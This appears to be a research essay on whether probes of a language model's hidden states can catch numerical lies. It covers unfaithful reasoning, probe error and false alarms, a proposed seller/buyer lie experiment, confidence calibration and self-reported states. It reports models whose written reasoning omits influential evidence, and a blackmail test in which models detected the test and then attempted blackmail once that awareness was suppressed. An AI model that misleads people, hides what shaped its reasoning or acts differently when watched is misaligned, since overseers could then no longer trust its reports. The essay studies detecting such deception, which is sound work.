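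The researchers removed one supporting article at a time and ran the model again. When this had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not change accordingly in 23% of cases. The size of the effect had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning, but 0.57 with the change in the probe's reading. The probe also predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. When the researchers instead added fabricated evidence, the model concealed the evidence's influence only 2.9% of the time.

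Sarfati and colleagues' probes estimate whether a forecast is right. They don't recover a different forecast that the model represents but doesn't report, so calling them lie detectors, as the paper does, is too strong. Any change in the forecast must come from a change in the hidden states, so it isn't surprising that a probe on those states tracks it better than the written reasoning does. The result does show that the reasoning can leave out evidence that influenced the forecast. This makes the explanation misleading, but the forecast may still match the model's internal estimate.

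Another result supports the first condition. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer before reasoning, it mostly gave the same answer and confidence as it did after reasoning. A detector might therefore be able to read a forecast before the reasoning starts, although most of these forecasts were names or short phrases rather than quantities. In Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems, by contrast, answers formed mostly during the written reasoning.

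### 40 million or 60 million?

If the first three conditions hold for the airport, the remaining problem is precision. On a log₂ scale, the gap between the estimate and the answer is

log₂(60/40) = 0.58

The probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained on scientific papers had a median error of 19%, or about 0.25 on this scale. If its errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be 0.25/0.674, or about 0.37. The gap would then be about 1.6 standard deviations, so the probe would be informative but not reliable for a single answer.

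The next table assumes that every model answers 60 million, but that honest models represent 60 million internally while lying models represent 40 million. The detector flags an answer when the probe's reading is at or below a limit.

| Limit | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 49 million | 78% | 22% |
| 40 million | 50% | 6% |
| 33 million | 23% | 1% |

If one answer in 100 were a lie, even the strictest limit would produce more than four false alarms for every lie it caught.

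The real figures would probably be worse, because the probe had an R² of only 0.51. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.37, this R² would mean that the numbers in the papers had a standard deviation of only about 0.53. Most of them would lie within about 45% of a typical value, which is implausible for scientific papers. So the errors can't follow a normal distribution with that spread, and some must be far larger. An error that large could make an honest answer look like an enormous lie.

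The probe also decoded numbers written in the text. An estimate that the model never writes has no token of its own, so it may be harder to find.

A probe for one kind of quantity could be much more precise. If it matched the 2.3% median error from artificial prompts, the airport gap would be about 12 standard deviations, but that precision depended on nearly identical prompts. Averaging the readings from several rewordings of the question could also reduce the error. Four versions would halve the standard deviation if their errors were independent, but a probe that misreads one airport would probably misread it in the same direction each time.

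### Testing a numerical lie

A search in December 2026 found no study that directly tests whether hidden states reveal the estimate behind a numerical lie. Such a test could use an open model and quantities it knows only roughly, such as passenger numbers, prices or distances:

1. Researchers ask about each quantity neutrally, in many different wordings, and use the typical answer as the model's estimate.
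2. They train a probe to predict this estimate. The training prompts also include irrelevant numbers and honest tasks in which the answer differs from the estimate.
3. They give the model a reason to mislead, for example by having it play a seller in some prompts and a buyer in others. The prompts never suggest a figure.
4. They apply the probe, without retraining it, to quantities that it has not seen before.

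If the model lies, its answer should be higher when it plays the seller and lower when it plays the buyer, while the probe's reading stays near the neutral estimate. If the reading moves with the answer, either the role changed the model's estimate or the probe is detecting the planned answer. To help tell these apart, researchers could include prompts with new evidence, which should change the estimate, and prompts that tell the model to write a particular number, which should not.

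Researchers could also check whether the model uses the decoded estimate. If the seller's inflated price depends on the estimate, replacing the hidden state that encodes 40 million with one that encodes 80 million should roughly double that price. If the price stays the same, the model may have produced it without using the estimate.

A probe would also have to beat simpler methods. The most obvious is to ask the same question neutrally in a new conversation, which works on closed models too. This would fail if the model misled people consistently, or if its estimate came from documents available only in the original conversation. Another method is to analyze the visible text. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write free answers, a classifier based on ten features of the text can match or beat probes on hidden states. They also found that unreliable correctness labels can make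 a probe look successful even on new kinds of questions.

The model might also recognise the experiment as a test. In a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted it, and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed hidden-state directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. A study of numerical lies could likewise underestimate how often models mislead if they recognise the test.

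### Stated confidence

Models also give numbers about themselves, such as "90% sure". An overconfident guess is misleading in exactly this way, because the confidence is wrong even if the figure is the model's best estimate. Researchers can check stated confidence by grouping answers with similar confidence and counting how many were right. The expected calibration error is

ECE = sum over groups of (n/N) · |share correct − average confidence|

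where n is the number of answers in the group and N is the total. If a model claims 80% confidence in 100 forecasts and gets 50 right, its error is 30 percentage points.

Sarfati and colleagues found that probes had a much lower calibration error than stated confidence, both in their forecasting model and in two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. This doesn't prove that the hidden states contain more information than the stated confidence, because the probes were trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes and the stated confidence wasn't corrected in this way. Suppose a model stated 90% confidence whenever it was right and 80% whenever it was wrong. Its confidence would be badly calibrated but would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and changing 90% to 100% and 80% to 0% would remove the calibration error. The misplaced thresholds in yes-or-no questions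 are a similar problem.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, tested confidence using words rather than quantities. They gave six open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, 2,406 definitions in English or Chinese and asked for the matching words. For the definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. It still picked "unilateralism" from four options, and it produced the word all 20 times when the researchers told it the first letter was "u".

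Before any attempt, each model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could pick the word from four options. These ratings were no better than chance at separating the words a model could name from those it couldn't. Every signal that Xia and colleagues computed from the model itself did separate them, and two were available before the model wrote anything. They recommend using measurements of the model, rather than its stated confidence, to judge whether a name is reliable.

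However, the comparison makes the ratings look somewhat less accurate than they were, because the question was about recognising a word rather than naming it. Among the English words that the models failed to name and that had a clear result on the recognition test, the models recognised about 11 for each one they did not. A high rating for a word the model couldn't name was therefore often justified.

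### Ratings of internal states

Some numbers that models give can't be checked against an external fact. In Martorell and Bianchi (2026), *Don't Ask*, eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rated how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked for ratings at every turn of 100 conversations per model and compared them with the outputs of linear probes for the same states. They had trained the probes on responses the models wrote when told to be, for example, happy or sad.

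Over the conversations, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the probe readings fell. Within individual turns, the probe's reading before the question had a clear positive relationship with the rating in only 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state. Even in those, it accounted for just 2.0% of the variation in ratings. When the researchers read the probe after the question, just as the model was about to answer, 19 combinations showed a clear positive relationship, and in those the reading accounted for 13.6% of the variation.

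Asking the question changed the state that the probe measured. The reading shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the model's last response caused an equally large shift, so the effect doesn't depend on asking about feelings.

Steering along the probes' directions changed the ratings as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, which suggests that the models use this information when they produce a number. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating followed the interest probe much more closely than the happiness probe. Larger models did no better on this measure.

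A mismatch between a rating and an earlier probe reading is therefore weak evidence that a model is misreporting its state, because the question may have changed that state before the model answered. Asking for its "real" estimate of the airport's passengers could also change its state. Researchers who want to know what estimate the model represented when it first answered 60 million should use hidden states from before the follow-up question.
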